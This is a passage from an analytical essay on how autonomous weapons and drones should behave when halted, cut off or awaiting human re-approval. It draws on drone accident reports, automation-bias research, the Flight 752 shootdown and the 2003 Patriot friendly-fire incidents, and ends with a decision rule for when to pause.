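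In Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, describes a system that automates 95% of the interception. An operator watches the incoming drones, picks one and orders the strike, and the interceptor does the rest by itself. The operator therefore decides before the flight, and a later order to halt would work only if the interceptor could still receive it.

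### Returning

Large drones store a route that they fly automatically if they lose contact with their crews. The US Air Force calls the Reaper's route its "emergency mission". Under the Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), crews check this route at least once an hour, along with the fuel, engine and data link. On the way home they delete each waypoint after passing it, presumably so that a drone that loses its link near the base doesn't turn back toward a point it passed hours earlier. Crews also set a "bingo" fuel level, at which the drone has just enough fuel to get home with its normal reserve, and may not deliberately delay the return past that point. This level works like the return deadline in the munition example, but is measured in fuel.

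The Global Hawk needs more preparation because it flies so far. If its engine stops, its batteries allow about 45 minutes of controlled flight, so planners try to keep an approved emergency airfield within 150 nautical miles (278 km) of every point on the route. The host country has to approve each airfield abroad. If no approved airfield is within gliding range, whoever ordered the mission accepts the risk. A weapon can also be set to return by default if it receives no message. In the Cold War, American nuclear bombers turned back at a set point unless they received an order to continue.

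A stored route can fail if the computer that holds it fails. On 7 January 2016 the flight computer of a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, had a memory fault and reset. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 08-3245* (2017) concludes that the drone then lost its command link and began its emergency mission, which the fault had probably also corrupted. It flew towards a wrong waypoint at a wrong altitude and gradually descended into the ground. A drone that a crew has halted because of a software fault could have the same problem, so its route home should be stored in a separate computer with its own navigation.

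Two months later, another Predator crashed because its crew wrongly believed it was flying home. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 07-3198* (2017), the pilot's console locked up and the data link failed at the same moment. The crew switched control to a second console. The link returned for a few seconds, long enough to show the drone flying its emergency route, then failed again because a satellite station had cut the signal to the drone. Crews call this muting, and it forces a drone into its emergency mission.

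An instructor helping the crew asked the station to restore the signal. Commands could then reach the drone again, but the crew still received nothing from it and assumed the link was still dead. The drone had left its route home and was following commands from the second console. The throttle lever on that console had been used to control the camera's zoom and was pulled fully back, which set the engine to idle. With its speed setting locked, the drone descended until it hit the ground.

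In August 2023, a Reaper drone lost its uplink as it touched down on a runway and automatically took off again. Restoring the link ended the fallback before anyone was ready to take over, and the drone stalled four seconds later and crashed. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot had not carried out the go-around procedure and that the sensor operator had not checked the throttle and pitch settings while the link was down. A restored signal therefore shouldn't count as re-approval for a halted weapon. The weapon should keep following its fallback until a person who can see its status and has checked the controls deliberately takes over.

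These accidents don't show how often returning fails, because a drone that loses its link and lands safely doesn't get an accident report. The March 2016 investigator thought losing the return signal was too common to be a significant cause by itself, which suggests that most such losses end harmlessly.

A commander who halts a drone and then loses contact may not know whether the fallback worked, because some drones disappear. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost its return signal over Afghanistan in July 2011 and never came back, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-1B T/N 06-3174*. Another vanished in September 2017 while operating normally at 13,000 feet. The Air Force found that neither radar controllers nor a fighter in the area had detected it with certainty, even near its emergency route, and searchers had not found the wreck when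 the investigation ended.

### False signals and live weapons on the way home

An enemy can interfere with a return by faking satellite navigation signals. If false signals make a drone's computer place it 5 km east of its true position, the drone will steer west to correct and arrive 5 km west of the runway. Its computer will still show it on its stored route, and if it has lost its link, its operators cannot correct the error.

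The best-known suspected case is the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011. Responsible Statecraft states as fact that Iranian forces tricked the drone into landing, but American officials blamed a malfunction at the time. Similar fears arose in April 2026 over an MQ-4C Triton, a US Navy surveillance drone. The Aviationist reports that it was returning to Italy when its transponder signalled a lost link. It descended from 52,000 feet to 9,500 in just under 15 minutes, signalled a general emergency and vanished over the Persian Gulf, apparently heading towards Iran.

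The Navy later confirmed a crash. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) called equipment failure more likely than jamming, and a former CENTCOM spokesman told Responsible Statecraft that the drone had probably lost contact with its ground station. The crash is therefore weak evidence of false signals, but it shows that a drone can get into trouble on a return flight that should have been routine.

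Inertial navigation is a partial defence against faked satellite signals because it works out a position from the drone's own movements, though its errors grow with time. The Reaper manual requires every combined inertial and satellite unit to work at take-off, and at least two to be working for the crew to continue after one fails. If the inertial and satellite positions drift apart during a halt, the drone could stop using the satellite signal and head for a crash site at sea. A cheap munition may have nothing to check the satellite signal against.

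A halted drone may also return with live weapons. Under the Reaper manual, the pilot must confirm that the switches are safe and the parking brake is set before a ground crew approaches to disarm it. A pilot without a link can't confirm either. A drone that returns on its own with weapons aboard should therefore stop somewhere remote on the airfield, and everyone should stay clear until its crew regains contact or specialists make it safe.

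The flight home can fail for ordinary reasons too. In August 2025 a Reaper's engine stopped on the way back from a 19-hour mission. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 13-004245*, the crew still had control, picked a fairly isolated patch of flat ground and landed there. Nobody was hurt, and the military recovered the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest. A drone without a link would have had to choose a landing site itself or use one from a list made before take-off.

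### Aborting

The mildest abort, called wave-off on Switchblade munitions, cancels an attack but keeps the weapon flying. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* describes an operator cancelling an attack seconds before impact and later ordering the munition to attack again. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) reports that AeroVironment (AV) kept the function in the versions it unveiled in October 2025.

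Waving off a munition requires a working link during its final dive, when the link is weakest. The horizon formula from the air-defence example also applies to radio links. Over perfectly flat ground, an operator with an antenna 2 metres up loses direct contact with a munition 30 km away when it drops below about 34 metres. A munition diving at 160 km/h on a 15-degree slope would be out of contact for its last three seconds. Trees and hills block the signal sooner, and jammers near the target may cut it earlier. A relay aircraft can restore the line of sight but may not overcome the jamming.

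Enemy jamming can therefore prevent a crew from waving off the weapon without stopping its attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security. Newer versions can do more on their own. AV (2026) announced a $186 million US Army order that includes a model with automatic target recognition and better navigation where satellite signals are unreliable. A crew that relies on wave-off to stop an attack needs to know which of these functions keep running after the link is lost.

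A weapon can self-destruct without a communications link if a timer or fuel gauge triggers it. The radar-hunting Harpy destroys itself if it finds no target before its fuel runs out. When a target radar switched off, Britain's now-retired ALARM missile climbed, opened a parachute and listened for the radar as it drifted down, so it could wait only as long as the descent lasted. The Israeli Harop, which came after the Harpy, keeps an operator in control and can fly home and land.

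The Harpy's arrangement resembles the rules that require mines to deactivate themselves, and it suits a weapon that nobody can contact. It is a poor response to a suspected fault, because the Harpy keeps searching and attacking until the timer or fuel gauge ends its flight. A halt has to stop the search as well as set when the flight ends.

It also matters whether the weapon explodes its warhead or disarms it and crashes. Exploding leaves less for an enemy to capture, but the blast and fragments endanger anyone underneath. Disarming avoids a large explosion, but someone may find an unexploded munition with its electronics intact. Disarming is usually better over a town, while exploding may be better over open sea or an empty battlefield.

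The Global Hawk manual has planners choose crash sites in advance. "Termination points" are spots on unpopulated land where a drone can crash, and "ditch points" are places at sea away from shipping lanes and oil rigs. Planners may load only approved points into a mission plan. In the United States, termination points must be on military ranges or other military land. The same approach would work for a munition with a short list of empty fields, provided it keeps enough battery power to reach one.

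Uncrewed boats can sink at sea, but they don't always do so. In September 2022 an uncrewed boat, widely thought to be Ukrainian, washed up near the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, and Russian forces blew it up. A halted attack boat could avoid this by flooding itself in deep water once its fuel falls below a set level. If it only stops, it will drift with its explosives aboard, and its owner may not be able to find it.

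Many weapons, such as Stinger missiles and ordinary shells, cannot be aborted once fired, so a halt can only prevent the next shot. A drone also cannot be aborted once it is heading to its target and can no longer receive orders.

### Drones that carry on without contact

In Ukraine, jamming is so common that armies design drones to attack through it. They usually use terminal guidance, in which the operator selects a target on a screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports CSIS findings, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, that this guidance raises the share of small attack drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. One company sells a module for $50 to $100. Manufacturers have an interest in high figures, but even half that improvement would explain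 why armies want the guidance.

*Stop Saying "AI"* describes such autonomy as a fail-safe that lets a mission succeed when interference breaks the operator's control. In engineering terms, that is closer to fail-operational than fail-safe, because the weapon can still attack after the failure.

The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in less than a year, and that a human decides on each strike. Both can be true if the operator picks the target before the link fails. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, worked roughly like this. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

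Other drones look for targets by themselves. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Russia has also built a version of its Molniya attack drone with no radio control link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes the standard Molniya as a plywood aircraft with a declared range of up to 40 km. The new version carries a camera and a computer that handle navigation, search and the final dive.

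Ukraine may have tried something similar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a reported test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets and attacked. A second article in Small Wars Journal says the attack reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting and is building his own interceptor system. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. The Molniya is better evidence that such weapons exist, but neither case shows how often they hit the right target.

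An operator can halt a drone with terminal guidance until the link fails, but nobody can halt the radio-free Molniya after launch. If one Molniya attacked an ambulance, its owner could stop launching others and correct the software, but could not stop those already flying. Any fallback would have to be on board, such as a time limit, a boundary on the search area or a test that makes the drone abort when its camera image is poor.

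### Why a one-way drone doesn't come home

Such a drone has little reason to return. Keeping enough power for the flight back would roughly halve its reach, for example from 40 km to 20 km. Soldiers would have to disarm its live warhead when it came back, and an enemy could follow it to its operators. The drone is also cheap, and an army that accepts a hit rate of 10–20% already loses most of its drones without hitting anything.

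Small drones are also cheap enough to abort. If a crew halts one, the link then fails and the drone crashes itself on empty enemy ground, the crew loses one drone and perhaps misses one target. The case for requiring a halted weapon to abort is much stronger for an attack drone than for a ship's last gun.

It is harder to defend a rule that every drone, even one that nobody has halted, must be in contact with a person before it attacks. An enemy could then protect any target by jamming the area around it. Drone units would lose most of the gains from terminal guidance, and some would probably ignore the rule.

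Much depends on what "contact" means in the rule. The rule could require a live link until impact, or only that a person has chosen the particular target and not withdrawn the choice.

| What happens | Rule requiring a live link until impact | Rule requiring a person to have chosen the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The link holds throughout | May attack | May attack |
| A person chooses a target, then jamming cuts the link | Must abort | May attack |
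| A person chooses a target and halts the drone, then jamming cuts the link | Must abort | Must abort, if the drone has stored the halt |
| The drone has no link and searches for its own target | Must abort | Must abort |

The looser rule permits most of the strikes that Ukraine's ministry describes and forbids what the radio-free Molniya does. Its weakness is that circumstances can change after the operator approves a strike. A truck that was carrying ammunition when the operator chose it may have stopped beside a school bus by the time the drone arrives.

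A time limit would reduce that risk. Suppose approval expires 90 seconds after the drone loses contact. At 100 km/h, the drone would cover 2.5 km in that time, so it could finish an attack if it lost the link near the target, where jamming is often worst, but not if it was 10 km away. The Decoder reports that automatic target recognition in Ukraine now reaches up to 2 km, so the drone could still use it under a 90-second limit.

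Armies can also make the stricter rule easier to follow by keeping drones in contact with their operators. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Russia has also been using mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, to stay in contact at long range, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. A cable limits how far a drone can fly, and a mesh needs enough drones in the right places, so drones using either still need a fallback.

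Outsiders will find it hard to check whether an army follows whatever rule it adopts. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no video or operator logs behind. If a drone without a link destroys the wrong vehicle, even its operators may never learn of the mistake, and then nobody will prevent another.

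## How long can the wait last, and what if no one answers?

A halted weapon that still has its link can ask a person whether to resume, then wait until that person answers. People can be slow. On USS Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed between the first report of a mistake and an order to stop. The ship in the worked example can spare about 18 seconds when a fast missile is coming.

### From the request to the answer

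Re-approval has five steps. The supervisor must notice the request, rebuild a picture of the situation, judge the anomaly, decide, and transmit the decision to the weapon. The table gives illustrative times in seconds for two kinds of request. In a full inquiry, the supervisor decides whether the weapon is sound. With a prepared question, the supervisor decides only whether the weapon may fire at one track, and the console already shows that track, the reason for the halt and what another sensor detects.

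| Step | Full inquiry | Prepared question about one track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the request | 3 | 3 |
| Rebuild the picture | 12 | 5 |
| Judge the anomaly | 15 | 0 |
| Decide | 5 | 4 |
| Transmit the answer | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 15 |

Fifteen seconds is an optimistic estimate for judging an anomaly, since investigators can need months. Even with that estimate, the full inquiry would take too long against the fast missile, though not against the slow one, which leaves about 75 seconds. The supervisor has just enough time to answer the prepared question in either case. If two fast missiles arrive together and the supervisor takes them one at a time, the second answer comes after 30 seconds, which is too late.

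The supervisor may also have been watching a quiet screen for hours. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that in 2004 the general in charge of the US Army's air-defence school asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, led the Army's study of how its crews came to shoot down two friendly jets in 2003. He writes that people who monitor a machine are slower to notice problems and take the right action than people who operate it by hand, and that they also lose their manual skills. Freedburg (2017) attributes deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets to this difficulty in switching from watching to directing.

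Researchers have measured the delay most often in driving simulators. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people rode in a simulated automated car at 70 miles an hour. When the car asked them to take back control in non-emergency conditions, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more.

These times don't carry over directly to weapons, because taking hold of a steering wheel is much easier than judging a radar track, and a missile alarm is more urgent than a polite request. The spread of times is more useful. A deadline based on the average driver's time would be too short for the slowest drivers, and a weapon's deadline also has to allow for its slowest supervisor.

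### Consent or veto

Under management by consent, a weapon fires only if an operator authorises the shot. Patriot works this way in semi-automatic mode, and so does a halted weapon while it holds fire. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which is called management by exception.

A slow supervisor causes opposite errors under the two arrangements. Suppose a system labels 100 tracks as missiles, and its supervisor judges 80% of them in time, always correctly. During a raid, 90 of the tracks are real missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. After the raid, when the aircraft are coming home, 5 are missiles and 95 are friendly aircraft.

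| | Missiles nobody fires at | Friendly aircraft the weapon fires at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the raid, by consent | 18 | 0 |
| During the raid, by exception | 0 | 2 |
| After the raid, by consent | 1 | 0 |
| After the raid, by exception | 0 | 19 |

The supervisor is equally good in all four rows. Requiring consent has serious drawbacks during the raid and only minor ones afterwards, so a commander who can tell when a raid has ended could start requiring it then.

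Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two arrangements in a 2002 experiment. Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. They worked by hand, by consent and by exception, with a decision aid that was right either always or 95% of the time. They performed clearly better with management by consent than with either of the others. But the group was small, and the experiment didn't test people under attack, when requiring consent has the greatest drawbacks.

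People also approve actions they haven't understood, a failure of consent that the table leaves out. In a 2001 study by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, 30 airline pilots flew eight simulated descents in which the cockpit automation proposed actions for their approval. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the air traffic controller's instruction or between the instruction and what the automation was about to do. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when short of time. They missed the most conflicts when the automation did more than they expected.

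Suppose the supervisor in the example approves half of the tracks without checking them. After the raid, management by consent now leads to shots at 38 friendly aircraft, and management by exception to shots at 57. Consent is still better, but it has lost most of its protection. Witnesses made a similar point to the US Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

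### Why people agree with the machine

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with 80 students who did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong prompt, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments in front of them were correct.

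Missile crews are better trained than students, but training doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated decision to kill, and then had a robot give them advice. When the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

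The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on how the system's designers had treated its users, traces this trust to decisions that others made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this did not reach the crews' training or procedures, and the crews believed the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and concluded that crews with so little preparation should not operate such a lethal system.

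The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against ballistic missiles that left too little time for manual approval. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned about relying on it. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

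Hawley was involved in these events and has an interest in his warning being proved right, but MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) quotes a similar judgement from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch.

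The Army has since taught crews to question the system's labels, but as of 2017 it had not lengthened their training much. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software when events did not follow the script.

Too little trust is also dangerous. Hawley accepts that a large raid of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insists on checking everything. This is a particular risk during a halt, because the crew has just seen the system make a mistake and may doubt correct labels. A request for re-approval should therefore give the supervisor something to check besides the label, such as the track's speed or another ship's identification of it. If the console shows only "missile, approve?", the supervisor will decide based on how much they trust the system rather than on evidence about the track.

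### What silence should mean

A timeout limits how long the weapon waits and sets what it does if no one answers in time. The weapon can stay halted, switch to a safer option or resume.

| Rule for silence | If an attack is real | If the weapon is faulty | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay halted | The attack gets through unless another weapon stops it | The weapon can't repeat its mistake | Patriot batteries after April 2003 |
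| Step down | The same, and the weapon may also leave or shut down | The weapon can't repeat its mistake and may end up somewhere safer | Nuclear bombers, automated cars |
| Resume | The weapon may stop the attack | The weapon may repeat its mistake | The Iranian operator's decision on Flight 752 |

The best argument for resuming is that silence may mean the supervisor is dead. If a missile has destroyed the control room, a halted gun that needs approval from there will still be waiting when the next missile arrives. But a crew that doesn't see the request can't stop the weapon from resuming. Treating silence as approval turns management by consent into management by exception, with a supervisor who may not be at the console.

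Silence can also be a sign that the weapon is faulty, because a power failure or a damaged cable can affect both the weapon and its link. Suppose that 10 of every 100 halted weapons are faulty, and that supervisors fail to answer 20% of requests from sound weapons but 50% of requests from faulty ones. Then 18 sound weapons and 5 faulty ones get no answer. A rule that lets weapons resume when no one answers would release these 23, of which 22% are faulty, compared with 10% of all halted weapons.

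An enemy who can jam the link benefits whether the rule is to stay halted or to resume when no one answers. Jamming disarms a weapon that stays halted. If the weapon resumes, it does so without supervision, and the enemy might then use decoys to make it fire at the wrong targets. A backup channel weakens both tactics and helps more than any refinement of the rule.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a timeout for automated cars that keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's help. When such a car meets conditions it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over, and it must strengthen the warning within four seconds if the driver doesn't respond. After at least ten seconds without a response, it begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane until it stops. It then stays stopped until a person makes it move. If the car has a severe fault,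 it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

Much of this would transfer to a halted weapon. The car strengthens its warning before the deadline, acts at the deadline without guessing why the driver is silent, and stays stopped until a person ends the stop. A weapon could strengthen its warning by calling a second officer on a different channel.

The car's ten-second limit would not suit a weapon. The car keeps driving and braking for hazards throughout the countdown, covering about 360 metres at 130 km/h, because it is usually working properly and has only reached the limit of what it can do. A weapon has stopped doing its job before the countdown starts, because someone has lost confidence in it. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would also have missed a ten-second limit, which matters less in a car that then stops gently than in a ship that is left undefended.

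From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers that took off on a warning of attack flew to a set point outside enemy territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. The Air Force first called this procedure "fail safe" and later "positive control". It left crews nothing to interpret, because they went home whether the warning was false, the radios had failed or the officer who should have given the order was dead.

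Under the rule, an enemy who cut every channel would have turned the bombers back without firing at them, so the Air Force spent heavily on extra channels, including an airborne command post. On 24 November 1961, its bomber headquarters simultaneously lost contact with the warning centre and the radar station in Greenland that watched for Soviet missiles. Officers could not tell whether an attack or a breakdown had caused the silence, and bomber crews on the ground prepared to take off. A bomber already flying near Greenland radioed the station and learned that it was intact. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

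Turning back suited the bombers because they could fly again the next day, and nobody was relying on them to stop something in the next half-minute. When a ship's gun gets no answer, the only restrained rule is to stay halted, so the crew has to make sure somebody answers.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected an American counterattack and had moved air-defence units to positions around Tehran. Under the rules, the operator was not allowed to fire if a request for approval went unanswered.

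The times below come from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, which relies largely on Iran's own reports for them.

| Tehran time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off, with civil and military clearance |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it and takes it for a threat, probably a cruise missile |
| 06:14:19 | According to Iran, he tries to describe the target to his coordination centre |
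| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The first missile appears to detonate |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

Two errors had to combine before he reached that point. According to *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), from Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, the crew had not realigned the launcher to north after moving it, so every bearing on the screen was wrong by 107 degrees (Iran later said 105). The airliner was climbing from the airport to the south-east, but appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator's message then did not reach the coordination centre, which had cleared the same flight to start its engines about 20 minutes earlier. Janes (2020) notes that the centre might have recognised the alignment error if it had received the message.

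According to Iran's investigators, an operator who can't reach the centre and doesn't receive the command to fire has no authority to fire. They describe this rule as one more layer of protection against error, which failed because the operator ignored it.

The Canadian investigators checked that claim and found nothing to contradict it. In *Command and Control Failures*, the part of their report on the chain of command, they accept that Iran had probably delegated authority to lower levels than usual that night, but consider it very unlikely that the operator could launch without approval. They could not confirm that he tried to call. The coordination centre's recordings contain no such message, so the only evidence of the attempt is Iran's account.

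The finding that he fired without approval is therefore sound, but the Canadians reject Iran's conclusion that he alone was responsible. Nine flights had left the airport that morning before Flight 752, and some of them should also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. If the operator had been checking targets with his superiors as required, they had several chances to notice the error. *Command and Control Failures* also finds no evidence of jamming, and suggests that the communications system or the staff were overloaded. Iran has not explained why the operator had no backup channel.

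RFE/RL's *Iranian General* reports that a senior Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. According to the timeline, he had 43 seconds from detecting the target and 20 from the failed call. He might have felt that he had less, since a cruise missile would have been closing on him throughout. After the first launch, he had another 30 seconds to try the centre again, but he fired a second missile instead.

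For a halted weapon, the lesson of this case is more about enforcing the rule than about the rule itself. "No answer means no shot" was the right rule that morning, but it was only a procedure, and a frightened person could break it. An interlock that needed a code from the coordination centre would have enforced it. The same interlock would also have stopped the launcher from firing at a real cruise missile if the network was overloaded, which is most likely during a raid. Requiring a weapon to hold fire when no one answers is tolerable only if there is a second way to get an answer.

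### The danger of leaving the fallback

By Iran's account, the launcher was on standby from 04:54, when the crew moved it, until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. The Canadian investigators doubt this and suspect that the unit was operating all along. But their missile experts accepted that if standby meant switching the radar off, the misalignment would have been harder to notice. In that case, the crew would have brought the misaligned launcher back into service without seeing it track any aircraft whose position they knew.

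The American shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003 is a clearer example. Ten days earlier, a Patriot crew had destroyed the RAF Tornado ZG710. Commanders, apparently wanting a second look before each shot, responded with a near halt. According to Hawley, batteries lowered their launchers to standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could still track and classify targets, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

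Two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from a command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to be prepared, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher ready fired. Its interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the nonexistent missile, then found and hit one of the jets, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

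US Central Command's official summary gives a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it concluded that two batteries and the command post each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement made all three more confident, and the command post "then ordered that two missiles be launched". The newspaper's account of the summary doesn't mention standby or automatic mode.

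The accounts may describe the same order. Hawley calls the instruction to make the launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage", and an official writing a short summary could have recorded it as one. The accounts may instead disagree about whether the director meant to fire. Hawley's reconstruction is credible because his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people at the Army's air-defence school, but no other public account confirms it.

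The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Central Command's spokesperson said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation.

If Hawley is right, standby did exactly what commanders wanted for as long as it lasted. The danger came when one short order ended it while a track on the screen met the conditions for firing. On standby, nothing could fire unless a person acted, but once a launcher was ready, the system would fire unless a person stopped it. Staying halted and resuming were each safe enough by themselves that day, in the sense that the crews knew both modes, but nobody had designed the step between them.

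*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, attributes the malfunction behind the 2003 shootdowns to a considerable disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote Patriot's software. This is consistent with the officer understanding a switch setting as "get ready" when the computer processed it as a command to fire.

An officer who doubts a halted battery's report will naturally check it against a neighbouring battery, and here the second battery reported the same missile. MIT Technology Review quotes Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, who suspected that batteries close together were picking up one another's radar signals. If so, the second report did not independently confirm the first.

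After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in action, withdrew their authority to engage anything without specific approval, even in self-defence. Approval takes longer than a ballistic missile often allows, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. The order was imposed within days, but similar restrictions were still in force 14 years later, in 2017, partly because no date or condition obliged anyone to reconsider them.

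### What a re-approval should specify

The order "Bring your launchers to ready" covered only the state of the equipment, so the batteries' existing settings determined the rest. To avoid this, a re-approval would need to settle four things.

| Item | What the order should settle | What happened in April 2003, on Hawley's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Which track, or which class of object | The order named none, so the software's label decided |
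| Area | The airspace in which the weapon may fire and its interceptor may search | The interceptor found a jet near the false track |
| Duration | When the permission ends | The order had no reported time limit |
| Firing mode | Whether each shot needs approval | The batteries were in automatic mode without the director having it in mind |

Firing mode would have made the most difference. In semi-automatic mode, the launchers would have become ready and waited for a second order to fire. In those seconds, the director might have noticed the evidence that, according to the board, was already there. If Central Command's summary is right and the command post meant to fire, the extra step would probably not have helped, because everyone involved believed the missile was real.

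A limit on the area could have helped in either version, but only if engineers had built one into the interceptor. Postol argued that an interceptor should search only a small region after launch, and that two of those fired in 2003 changed course considerably to reach the jets. Naming the target would have helped less, because the director would have named the false track. Naming is more useful when the picture is confused and shows several tracks, since permission to fire at one then doesn't cover the others.

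A time limit keeps a permission from lasting longer than the reason for it and a halt from going unreviewed. When the time runs out, the weapon should return to the halt, not to its normal mode. A re-approval for a battery might read: "Engage track 41 only, as a ballistic missile, in the northern sector, for the next two minutes, one shot at a time on my command." The battery would repeat this back and add the mode it is actually in, which would have exposed the misunderstanding of April 2003.

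*Meaningful Human Command* describes how commanders delegate to people by stating their intent, assigning responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A halted weapon needs the rules, constraints and monitoring much more than the statement of intent. A good subordinate who knows the purpose of an order can fill its gaps sensibly, but the battery fired because it filled the gaps from its own settings.

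Reading out such an order takes about ten seconds, more than half the time that the ship in the worked example can wait when facing a fast missile. Crews could save most of that time with presets, so that pressing one button permits one shot at one marked track in semi-automatic mode, and the permission lapses after 30 seconds. The software would set the firing mode before it readied the launcher, and show the supervisor what the button will release. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military has fielded a system. Presets support that claim, since a crew that doesn't have the button when the halt begins can't add it during the raid.

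## How could a designer choose the fallback for a given system?

Someone has to choose a weapon's fallback, and build any presets it needs, long before anyone knows which track will be on the screen during a halt. One way to choose is to compare the average loss from pausing, which means holding fire until a person answers, with the average loss from letting the weapon fire at once. The comparison uses five quantities:

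- *q* is the chance that the track is not a real threat.
- *r* is the share of such mistakes that a pause would catch.
- *D* is the rise in leak probability that the pause causes.
- *F* is the loss from a mistaken shot.
- *H* is the loss if the attacking missile hits.

Pausing is better when

*q* × *r* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *D* × *H*

The left side is the harm that a pause prevents when the track is friendly, and the right side is the harm it allows when the track is a missile. In the example of a ship facing a fast missile, a 10-second pause leaves no time for a second shot, so *D* is 0.21. If the pause catches half of the mistakes and a mistaken shot is as bad as a missile hitting the ship, the crew should hold fire when *q*, the chance that the track is harmless, is above 0.21 / 0.71, or about 0.30.

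The same condition can be written as odds:

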